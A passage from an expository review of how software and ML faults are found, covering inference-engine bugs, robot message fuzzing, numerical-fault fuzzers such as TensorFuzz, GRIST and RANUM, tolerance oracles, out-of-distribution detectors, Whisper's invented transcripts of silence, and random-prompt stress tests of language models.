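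vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents an optional mode in which answers do not depend on batch size or order. Repeating the experiment in this mode would help: if the wrong answers persisted, rounding that varies with batch size could not be the cause. The outcome matters for the total as well, because Zhao and colleagues count flaws with a CVE entry among those confirmed by developers. In this case the entry came from VulDB, a separate vulnerability database, after one of its users reported the flaw.

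### Exceptional values in robot software

A robot's behavior, like a server's, depends on earlier events and on timing. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of tests on 17 robots, autonomous vehicles and robotics libraries. The testing tool, ASTAA, intercepts messages between a robot's parts, such as its sensors, planner and motors, while the robot or a simulation is running. During randomly chosen periods, it replaces a field in a message with an exceptional value from a list that includes NaN, Inf and very large integers. All other data passes through unchanged, so the robot continues to respond to its surroundings.

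Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. A bad value in a single field was enough to trigger 42% of them. But of the 133 bugs for which they could tell whether the surrounding messages mattered, 74 also needed suitable messages before or after the bad value. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with the limit. A test that sent one isolated message to a newly started vehicle would have missed this bug.

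Altering real messages also made it easier to reach deep faults, some of which appeared only if 10 to 14 fields met particular conditions. A random generator would almost never satisfy so many conditions at once, but a real message already satisfied most of them. GRIEF similarly keeps its requests valid and varies how they overlap.

About 69% of the bugs caused a crash or a hang. For many of the systems, though, the testers had no written safety rules to check. In one system that had such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or hang. In one particularly dangerous bug, a robot compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed was NaN, the comparison always returned false, so the robot never detected that it was too fast and kept accelerating. Most of the bugs would have been easy to prevent. Checking individual values for NaN and other nonsense would have stopped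 58, and checking that related values agree would have stopped another 40.

### Reported faults that a single-function test would miss

Crashes and hangs account for 68% of the symptoms in the inference-engine study, 69% of the robot bugs and 2 of GRIEF's 13 classified findings. These shares depend heavily on what users notice and which oracles testers apply, so they are a poor measure of how often each kind of fault occurs.

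The causes that Liu and colleagues recorded allow a better comparison with library fuzzers, which call one function at a time. These tools typically target mismatched tensor shapes, wrong data types, poor error handling and numerical faults, which together make up 131 of the 1,053 causes, or 12%. Another 17% are wrongly implemented algorithms, which a fuzzer could find if it had a correct version for comparison. At least 21% of the causes lie outside any single call, including incompatible software versions, missing components, wrong documentation and conflicts between jobs running at the same time. In llama.cpp, for example, several workers changed the same variable, which can't happen with only one worker. These shares are approximate because a broad category can contain faults of both kinds.

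*The Foundation Cracks* (2025), a study of language-model libraries, attributes escaped bugs to inadequate test inputs, oracles and test drivers (the code that sets up and runs a test). The faults described above differ in which of these three a tester would have had to improve to catch them.

| Fault | Condition that exposed it | Could random inputs to one function expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | Live traffic and routing rules | Not by testing the model's arithmetic |
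| Claude's faulty token search | Certain batch sizes and neighbouring operations | Yes, under the right conditions |
| Gemma 3's lower accuracy | Wrong use of an attention method | No, the whole model has to run |
| SGLang's adapter crash | Several valid requests close together | No |
| Robot ignoring its speed limit | NaN as the current speed | Yes, with a rule about speed |

Claude's faulty token search is the incident best suited to random-input testing. A tester could have sent random lists of probabilities to the approximate method, varied the batch size, and checked that the result always included the most probable token. Comparing results across hardware would also have worked, because Anthropic eventually reduced the fault to a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor. But the fault depended on the operations surrounding the method, so the method could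 have passed millions of random tests on its own and still failed inside the server.

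## Controlled experiments on numerical faults

A bug-finding campaign shows how many faults a tool found, but seldom how many it missed. In a controlled experiment, researchers measure how often each method triggers known faults, some of which they wrote on purpose. Numerical faults suit such experiments because a program can detect NaN and Inf without a correct output for comparison.

### Softmax and the logarithm after it

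An unprotected softmax overflows when a score exceeds the natural logarithm of the format's largest number. This limit is about 11.1 in half precision and about 88.7 in 32-bit floating point, where the largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Scores of 100 and 98 both exceed the 32-bit limit, so both exponentials become Inf and both probabilities become NaN.

For any number of classes, the standard repair of subtracting the largest score, m, gives

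pᵢ = e^(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − m)

Subtracting the largest score, m, from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^(−m), so the result stays the same. No exponent is now above zero, which rules out overflow. The largest score contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which rules out division by zero. The scores 100 and 98 become 0 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

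The next step can still fail. During training, a classifier's program usually computes the cross-entropy, a measure of error that uses the logarithm of each probability. Suppose the right class has a score of 120 and the wrong one a score of 0. The wrong class then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the logarithm comes out as −Inf instead of −120. Cross-entropy multiplies the logarithm for a wrong class by 0, and 0 × −Inf is NaN. The error measure is therefore NaN even though the classifier was right and almost certain. Any gap of more than about 104 between two scores has this effect. A stable program computes the logarithm directly from the scores, as

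log pᵢ = xᵢ − m − log Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − m)

which gives −120.

Many developers add a tiny constant inside a logarithm to keep its input above zero, but this can fail. *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation*, by Yan, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of a program that takes the logarithm of 10⁻¹⁰ + 1 − p. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so 10⁻¹⁰ + 1 rounds to exactly 1. If p has also rounded to 1, the logarithm receives zero. Writing 10⁻¹⁰ + (1 − p) would have prevented this, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero.

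In another example, a user divided by the sum of √v and a small constant, where v was the variance of some data. The constant made the division safe when v was zero, but training also needs the derivative of √v, which is 1/(2√v) and has no finite value at zero. The user got NaN after the program had been running for some time. A test that computes the model's output but not the derivatives would never trigger this fault.

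### A wrong answer without a NaN

Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, describe a fault in PyTorch 2.2.1 that produces an ordinary-looking number. It affects cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

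Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. The lengths should not affect the answer, since doubling y doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. But to avoid dividing by zero, PyTorch replaces any length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸. In the example, y has a length of 9.2263 × 10⁻⁹ and the true similarity is 0.91036. The replacement makes the denominator too large, so PyTorch returns

0.91036 × (9.2263 × 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.8399

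The surrounding program subtracts the similarity from 1 to get a distance and uses that to calculate the cost of moving resources. An 8% error in the similarity becomes a 79% error in the cost, which comes out as 0.1601 instead of 0.0896. The error grows as the vector gets shorter, and at a length of 10⁻¹⁰, PyTorch would return 1% of the true similarity. The program gives no sign that it has used the threshold, although a developer might call this intended behaviour because users can change the threshold.

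The chance that random inputs reach this fault depends on how the tester generates them. If a vector has three values, each uniform between −1 and 1, the chance that its length is below 10⁻⁸ is about 5 in 10²⁵. If the tester instead sets every bit of the three 32-bit numbers at random, tiny numbers are as common as huge ones, and the chance is about 6%. The tester also needs an oracle that detects a wrong number. Sharmin and colleagues compared PyTorch with NumPy. Multiplying y by a million and checking that the answer stays the same would also work.

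### TensorFuzz

TensorFuzz, the coverage-guided fuzzer by Odena and Goodfellow, was an early attempt to find such faults in trained networks. After each test, it takes some of the network's internal values, often just the final scores, and finds the nearest set it has stored. If the distance exceeds a threshold L, TensorFuzz adds the input to the seeds it mutates. Suppose L is 1 and the only stored scores are (2, 0). TensorFuzz discards an input with scores (2.3, 0.4), which is at a distance of 0.5, but keeps one with scores (6, 1), which is at a distance of about 4.1. Odena and Goodfellow preferred this method to neuron coverage, which a few dozen ordinary images can nearly exhaust.

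TensorFuzz picks seeds to mutate with a probability that falls exponentially with their age. The tester can limit how far the added noise moves any pixel from its value in the original image. This limit keeps the picture recognisable, so a change in the label is probably a mistake.

In the first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow searched for NaN and Inf values in a handwritten-digit classifier that was 98% accurate. They had deliberately implemented its cross-entropy badly and checked that no image in the dataset triggered the fault. TensorFuzz found a non-finite value in each of its ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in a million samples put the failure rate under that random distribution below about three in a million.

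The logarithm example suggests why TensorFuzz succeeded. Rewarding new scores tends to push the seeds towards more extreme scores, and a large enough gap between two scores causes the fault. However, TensorFuzz could also accumulate small changes over successive rounds. If the random search changed each original image only once, TensorFuzz's advantage may have come partly from larger changes rather than from its measure of novelty. A random search that kept mutating its own results would have separated the two effects.

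The bad code in this experiment was artificial, but the 2019 conference version of the study also reports broken error measures in popular public code. Catherine Olsson and David Andersen joined Odena and Goodfellow on that version, which combined the fuzzer with property-based testing. In property-based testing, a developer states a property that should always hold and a tool generates inputs to check it. The code repository describes TensorFuzz as a prototype.

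A second experiment tested a small character-level language model trained on Shakespeare. Odena and Goodfellow gave it an opening string and checked whether it continued with any of ten forbidden words, or with the same word many times in a row. TensorFuzz mutated the opening string and measured novelty using the model's internal state after processing it. The researchers used the same random seed each time, so any change in the output came from the opening string.

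TensorFuzz and random search each ran once, for 24 hours. Both produced repeated words, so random search was sufficient for this more common failure. TensorFuzz produced six of the ten forbidden words and random search only one, but with a single run of each, some of the difference may be luck.

The remaining experiment compared a 32-bit digit classifier with a copy that used 16-bit weights and internal values. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. Odena and Goodfellow then let TensorFuzz change each pixel by up to 0.4. For 70% of the images it tried, it found an altered version on which the classifiers disagreed. Random search, given the same number of mutations, found none. *DeepHunter* (2019), which presents a later fuzzer for neural networks, reports finding four times as many defects as TensorFuzz in a similar test, where MobileNet, an image classifier, was converted to lower precision.

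When the 16-bit and 32-bit models label an image differently, the 32-bit model may be the one that is wrong, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the 16-bit model is worse. Half-precision numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding usually changes a score of that size by a few hundredths at most. It can change the label only if the 32-bit model's top two scores were already almost equal. The experiment mainly found inputs close to a decision boundary, where an ordinary test set has few images.

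### Rounding or error? Oracles for short formats

The shorter the number format, the harder it is to tell a fault from legitimate rounding. Recent hardware supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating point. One common 4-bit format can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale factor shared by each block of numbers.

Checks for NaN and Inf may no longer catch every overflow. The largest value in E4M3, an 8-bit format, is 448. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, reports that an industry specification allows two responses to a larger result. The JAX library on Google's TPU chips produces NaN, whereas AMD's implementation stores 448, which these checks do not flag.

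Testers usually compare a GPU kernel's output with a reference and accept any difference below a fixed tolerance. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) explains why no single tolerance works well. Suppose a program computes 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 in bfloat16. Near 1,000, the numbers in this format are 4 apart, so 1,001 rounds to 1,000 and the answer is 0. A program that subtracts first gets 1. The first program's answer is off by 100% even though it rounds correctly at every step.

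Shi found that correct versions of one training operation in bfloat16 needed a tolerance of 0.00625 for normally distributed random inputs, but 0.125 for inputs whose rows were close to zero or nearly constant. A tolerance set for the second group is 20 times too loose for the first. The reference can also be less accurate than the kernel being tested. In one case the true value was about 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484, but the test rejected the kernel because the low-precision reference gave 0.0018158.

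Developers often loosen a test's error tolerance. Shi searched the histories of 11 libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One vLLM test allowed errors of up to 0.5 and missed a bug that made the code read from the wrong place in memory.

Shi's own tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error limit for each output value. The tester writes a reference program that states the number format at each step, and the tool works out how much rounding error could build up for that input. In an experiment with 124 planted faults that changed the behaviour of a kernel, numoracle detected 116, while four fixed tolerances detected between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs.

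The limits in numoracle's main mode assume that rounding errors average out to zero. Random inputs make this plausible because they vary the last digits of the numbers, but the assumption fails if all the values in a tensor are identical, since the same rounding error then repeats. For such inputs, numoracle offers a worst-case mode that doesn't need the assumption.

Checking for NaN during training also misses some faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes experiments that simulated permanent hardware faults during language model training. A standard safeguard skips an update when the error measure is NaN or Inf. Some 16-bit runs never diverged but still ended with up to about 400% worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. 8-bit runs mostly either tolerated the fault or failed visibly.

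### Steering an input towards the fault

Odena and Goodfellow argued that gradients might not help to find a NaN, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN. GRIST, the tool by Yan and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the input of a risky operation instead of its output. A logarithm fails at zero, so an input of 0.3 is closer to failure than one of 5. GRIST computes how each pixel affects the logarithm's input and changes the pixels to move that input towards zero. For an exponential, it pushes the input above 88.

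Yan and colleagues collected 63 public programs with 79 numerical faults. When they ran the programs ten times on their usual data, 34 of the faults never appeared. The tool GRIST triggered 78 of the 79 within half an hour. But 56 of the faults were in the collection because GRIST or an earlier tool, DEBAR, had detected them, so the collection is biased towards the kind of fault that GRIST can find.

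*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) improved on this with a tool called RANUM, which first draws 100 random combinations of inputs and weights. If none fails, it starts the gradient search from the one closest to failure. RANUM triggered all 79 faults in each of ten runs and was about 17 times faster than GRIST.

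Both tools need a person to write down when each operation fails. That is simple for a logarithm and difficult for, say, solving a system of equations. Sharmin and colleagues replaced the handwritten rule with a small classifier, which they call a soft assertion. They trained one for each of 25 functions as follows:

1. They ran the function on random inputs and changed each input step by step until the result switched between correct and faulty.
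2. They labelled the inputs by the direction that leads to the fault. If 20 and 30 work and 40 fails, the label for 20 and 30 is "increase" and the label for 40 is "no change".
3. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the label from the input.

Their tool, Soft Assertion Fuzzer, then runs a whole program, applying the classifier just before each risky function. Suppose a program computes e^(3x + 5) in 32 bits and the first random input is x = 10. The exponent is 35, and the classifier outputs "increase". The gradient shows that raising x by 1 raises the exponent by 3, so the fuzzer adds 10 to x to raise the exponent by 30. At x = 20 the exponent is 65, and the classifier outputs "increase" again. At x = 30 the exponent is 95, which is above the limit of 88.7. The classifier outputs "no change", and the fuzzer completes the run to confirm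 that the result is Inf. The fuzzer also stores earlier outputs. If the classifier's output was "increase" at x = 10 and "decrease" at x = 100, the next input will be between them.

The classifiers were not very accurate. Their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was between 0.61 and 0.67. This was good enough because a wrong prediction does little harm. The fuzzer checks every suspected fault by running the program and starts again from a new input if the prediction was wrong.

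The oracles check for more than NaN and Inf. Depending on the function, Sharmin and colleagues checked that the output was in its mathematical range, or compared it with the result of a rewritten formula, a more stable algorithm, another library or a higher-precision calculation. Comparing with a higher-precision calculation can attribute an error to the wrong step. For example, they report that 1,933,053,808 divided by 53 leaves a remainder of 35 in 32-bit floating point, although the right answer is 19. But such numbers are 128 apart at this size, so the program had rounded the input to 1,933,053,824 before calling the function, which correctly returned 35 as the remainder of that number.

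### Results on known and unknown faults

Sharmin and colleagues compared their fuzzer with GRIST, RANUM and three general-purpose Python tools: PyFuzz, which generates random inputs; Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer; and Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool. Each tool had 30 minutes per program. They used the 63 programs in Yan and colleagues' collection, which have 79 known faults, and 15 others from GitHub with no known faults.

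| Tool | Known faults found (of 79) | Faults found in 15 other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 23 | 3 |
| PyFuzz | 24 | 3 |
| Atheris | 25 | 3 |
| GRIST | 78 | 3 |
| RANUM | 79 | 3 |
| Soft Assertion Fuzzer | 79 | 13 |

When the general-purpose tools found a known fault, they took less than six seconds on average. They had half an hour for each program, so more time would probably not have helped them find many more.

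On the 15 other programs, each earlier tool found three faults, but the tools did not all find the same ones. GRIST and RANUM found failures in an exponential, a logarithm and a softmax. PyFuzz and Atheris found the cosine-similarity fault, in about three seconds, and two others that the gradient-based tools missed. Together the five tools found six of the 13 faults. The results therefore depended on the range of functions and oracles as well as on the search method. Sharmin and colleagues did not test a version that replaced the classifier's advice with a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the advice.

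Developers had confirmed only one of the 13 faults, and at least one of the others is debatable. A model for detecting tumours in brain scans scored several images with tumours just below 0.5, the threshold for reporting one. Sharmin and colleagues blamed the method that set the network's random starting weights. With a different method, the scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.97. But retraining from different starting weights produces a different network. Scores so close to 0.5 could also mean that the first network had learned very little, a training problem that need not involve an arithmetic error.

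### When random inputs are enough

Random sampling can trigger far more numerical faults than the roughly one third suggested by the general-purpose tools' low scores. On the same 79 faults, Li and colleagues ran RANUM without its gradient search, so that it only drew inputs and weights at random from their permitted ranges. It triggered the fault in 760 of 790 runs (96%), compared with 766 for GRIST.

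Much of the difference probably comes from the random weights. In a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 1,000 hidden ReLU units, if every pixel is uniform between 0 and 1 and every weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the final scores have a standard deviation of about 120. A gap of more than 104 among the ten class scores is then almost certain, so an unprotected logarithm fails on nearly the first try. Training produces much more orderly weights, which is why 100,000 random samples per run could miss the same kind of fault in TensorFuzz's trained classifier.

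A failure found with random weights may never happen in practice, because training might not produce such weights. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for complete tests, each with a training example that leads to suitable weights and an input that then causes the failure. Random sampling found one in 82% of runs and RANUM in 93%. Random sampling was faster on 29 of the 79 faults, often because it succeeded within a fraction of a second while RANUM spent several seconds calculating gradients. Even these tests are artificial, since each model was trained for only one step on one example. Li and colleagues also examined 53 of the faults in their original projects and judged that 13 needed no repair, for example because the program always used the same weights.

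Random inputs are therefore enough to find a fault when a reasonable share of the sampled range triggers it. The example program, e^(3x + 5), overflows whenever x is above about 27.9. Such values make up 36% of the range from −100 to 100 and none of the range from 0 to 1. A tester who samples the wider range finds the fault within a few tries, without any gradient or classifier.

Testers need guidance when they can't widen the range, as with the pixels of an image and the fixed weights of a trained model, or when only a narrow set of values fails. But gradients do not always find such a narrow set. Two of the 79 faults were divisions that failed only if the divisor was extremely close to zero, and RANUM never produced a complete test for either. For one of them, GRIST found a failing combination of input and weights 13 times faster than RANUM did, because it started from the program's own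 data, which happened to be close to failure.

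## Experiments on trained models given noise, nonsense and unfamiliar data

Before testers can count a trained model's failures on static, silence or strings of random characters, they have to decide what it should have done, because such inputs often have no correct answer. By contrast, testers can check for a numerical fault by comparing the output with a correct answer, though they may need a higher-precision calculation to find it.

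### What a model should do with a meaningless input

The right response to meaningless input depends on what the model can output. A classifier with a fixed list of classes can express doubt only through low confidence. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists three things a system can do after rejecting an image: ask a person to step in, move to a safe state, or make no prediction. Speech recognisers are easier to judge. As *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes, the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any text is an error. A chatbot can refuse, or say that the message is unreadable and ask what the user meant. Whatever it replies, it should stop generating text within a reasonable time.

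A program can check for low confidence, an empty transcript or a short reply, but usually only a reader can judge whether a request for clarification is sensible. A response can also pass one check and fail another, for example when a chatbot asks a polite question after 15,000 words of hidden reasoning.

A model's behaviour on meaningless inputs matters because deployed systems receive them by accident. A covered lens produces black pictures, callers fall silent, and a failed download can corrupt a file. The next program in the chain often can't distinguish the resulting output from a valid answer. Some developers would object that nobody needs a digit classifier to label static, and this objection has some force against tests that use unlikely inputs. A broken camera is more likely to produce a black picture than one with independent random pixels, so a failure on black pictures usually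 matters more.

### Image classifiers and detectors of unfamiliar input

In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that image classifiers could be over 99% confident about pictures that looked like static or abstract patterns to people. They evolved these pictures over many generations, keeping those that raised the classifier's confidence, so their experiment could not measure how often a random picture causes a confident mistake. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found that a handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. They still proposed low confidence as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because confidence is usually even higher on familiar ones.

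Later researchers copied their noise tests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes two sets of 10,000 noise images. The first is uniform noise. The second takes its values from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Clipping puts about 31% of the values at each extreme, so the second set has much more contrast. Neither set contains anything like a blank image.

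A detector of unfamiliar input gives each image a score and rejects images below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, this threshold accepted any image on which the classifier was more than 38% confident. Rejecting 5% of familiar images can be a problem when unfamiliar ones are rare. If 1,000 of a million images are meaningless, a detector that catches them all also rejects about 50,000 good ones, so only about one in fifty rejected images is meaningless.

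Bitterwolf and colleagues found faults in the tests of whether ImageNet classifiers can detect unfamiliar data. They inspected 400 random images from each of several collections used in these tests. In the two worst collections, 59.5% and 57.0% of the images showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the tests penalized detectors for correctly accepting them. They therefore built a new set, NINCO, of 5,879 photographs in 64 categories and checked every photograph by eye. Noise tests avoid this problem because static contains no objects.

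They also made 17 sets of 400 simple artificial images and suggested that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The table gives the share accepted for four combinations of detector and network. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal values are from those of familiar classes. ViM combines the internal values with the class scores.

| Detector and network | Black | White | One solid colour | Noise of extreme values |
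|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence, ConvNeXt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis, ConvNeXt | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 42.5% |
| ViM, vision transformer | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis, vision transformer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second detector rejected almost all pictures of a single solid colour but accepted every black one. A covered lens produces a black picture, and a tester who picked colours at random would have missed it. As with division by zero, adding a few special values to the random ones takes little effort and would have exposed the fault.

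Doing well on artificial images does not ensure that a detector will do well on photographs, or vice versa. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector had the best average result on NINCO, but it accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which ImageNet classifiers tend to label as sea lions, and 84% of those of doughnuts, which resemble bagels. On the same network, the Mahalanobis detector and ViM clearly beat plain confidence at detecting unfamiliar photographs, but each failed several artificial sets on at least 21 of the 26 networks tested.

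Some models are trained to estimate how probable an image is, so that improbable ones can be rejected. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of these models give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Another approach trains a network to reproduce familiar images and rejects any image it reproduces badly. But shifting a perfect copy by one pixel is enough to produce a large error.

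### Speech recognisers that transcribe silence

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences. The researchers judged 38% of these harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. In one example, a speaker describes a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript adds that "he killed a number of people". Whisper invented text more often for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of aphasia. Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described the same fault.

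In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech. They took most of the files from public sound collections and removed everything labelled as speech, singing or music. Only 3% of the files were generated white noise, pink noise (which is stronger at low frequencies) or silence. Whisper output words for 40.3% of the files.

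"Thank you" made up 25% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Phrases such as "subtitles by the amara org community" probably come from Whisper's training on video subtitles, which often contain text when nobody is speaking. The rate of invented text varied only moderately with the type of sound, from 31% to 49% across the six main categories.

The length of the recordings mattered more. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of them to fixed lengths and tested them alone. They also placed such sounds before, after or on both sides of 80 spoken clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

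| Length of added sound | Invented text, sound alone | Invented text, sound next to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 44.5% |

Testing only ten-second clips would have shown less than a fifth of the rate at 30 seconds. Whisper works in 30-second windows and applies extra rules to longer recordings, which may explain part of the rise. The percentages are too high for ordinary recordings because these 200 files triggered errors more often than most, with 70.5% of them producing text at their original lengths. The two columns also use different oracles. For sound alone, any word counts as an error. When real speech was present, Barański and colleagues counted only endless repetition and phrases from a list of those Whisper often invents, so they probably missed some errors.

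### Why the measured rates disagree

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports much higher rates for the same model. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 89.9% of 1,168 recordings of non-speech sounds, 97.0% of 600 pieces of music and 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise. If a lone full stop counts as an error, the rate is 100% for all three. Barański and colleagues discarded transcripts that contained only symbols. They also fixed the language to English, while Zolkepli let the model choose it. The recordings differed too, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. The room-noise rate is also imprecise. Even if the 42 clips were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 47% to 77%, and the clips were combinations of only six noise levels and seven lengths.

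The fault rarely appears in ordinary speech collections. Zolkepli searched for obvious failures, such as long repetitions or words transcribed where a separate program detected no voice. He found them in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds, but in only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube and podcasts. GigaSpeech's makers had cut its clips to the parts with speech, which removed most of the silence and background noise that trigger invented text.

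Speech recognisers other than Whisper also write text when given noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four of them did so for between 25.2% and 35.5% of the files in a noise test.

An oracle that penalises only invented text would give a perfect score to a recogniser that never writes anything. Zolkepli also tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained further on Malay speech and non-speech sounds. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech recordings, but it recovered 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. Among the five models he compared, those that invented less text also tended to miss more speech.

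He then trained large-v3 on both sounds with an empty transcript and clips in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. In 31 of 33 matched pairs of training runs, adding the spoken phrases reduced invented text on real voice-free recordings. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But it still wrote words for 47.8% of the real voice-free recordings, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

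Other repairs leave most or all of the model unchanged. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) adjusted a few of the network's attention heads, which cut invented text on non-speech by over 80%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) changed Whisper's internal values while it ran and reduced the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%.

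The simplest repair is to remove silence before Whisper receives the recording. Barański and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken. It can exceed 100% because invented words count as extra, and it was 104.8% on their mixtures of speech and other sounds. A program that cuts out stretches without speech reduced it to 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and common invented phrases from the transcript reduced it to 17.1%, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5%. The phrase filter also reduced invented text to 0%, but this result means little because the test identified invented text using the same list of phrases that the filter deletes.

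### Random prompts for language models

Text is harder to randomise than sound or images. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe RareTrap, a tool that generates nonsense prompts from a stated distribution and estimates how often they cause extreme behaviour. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents its tokens. The embeddings come from a second model, the surrogate, so the tool needs nothing from the model under test except its replies. RareTrap builds a prompt as follows:

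1. It draws 200 independent numbers from a normal distribution. Together they form a vector z.
2. For each of the 40 positions in the prompt, it turns z into a point among the surrogate's embeddings: e = μ + C^(1/2) Q R z. Here R is a rotation that differs from position to position, Q carries the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and C^(1/2) stretches the result to match the spread of real tokens. The average embedding, μ, is the centre. RareTrap draws the rotations and Q at random once and then keeps them fixed.
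3. It picks the token whose embedding is nearest to each point.
4. It joins the 40 tokens into text and sends this to the model under test.

The result is typically a short string of characters from several scripts, with no recognisable request.

Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of extreme behaviour. The first was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. The second was repetition, which they scored as

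r = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

where D₂ is the number of different two-token sequences in the answer divided by the total number of such sequences, and D₃ and D₄ are the same for three and four tokens. If half of the sequences of each length are different, r is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. They counted a score of 0.99 or more as a failure. An answer reaches that score when each share falls to about 22%, so it can still contain a fair amount of varied text.

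To study rare failures, RareTrap tests 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest or most repetitive answers. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts, accepting only changes that keep the answer's length or repetitiveness above the level reached so far. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts, and RareTrap again keeps the top 100. Each round reduces the estimated probability by a factor of ten.

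With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, for example, the level rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. With independent random prompts, a tester would need about 9,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer.

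The table gives results for nine of the twelve models, all with the same small surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model | At least 20,000 tokens | Repetition score of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 1.3% | Not tested |
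| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.03% | Not tested |

Most of these failures are too common to need a clever search. On Phi-4-reasoning, all 200 initial prompts produced both kinds of failure.

The figures depend heavily on the kind of nonsense used. Nemotron-Nano-9B gave very long answers to 54.5% of test prompts built from its own embeddings, compared with 0.93% of prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. With the same 100 random vectors, the model's median answer ran to the length limit when Eshra and colleagues accounted for how real embeddings are spread, but was 592 tokens when they did not. They therefore present the figures as a common yardstick, not as estimates of how often users would see such failures.

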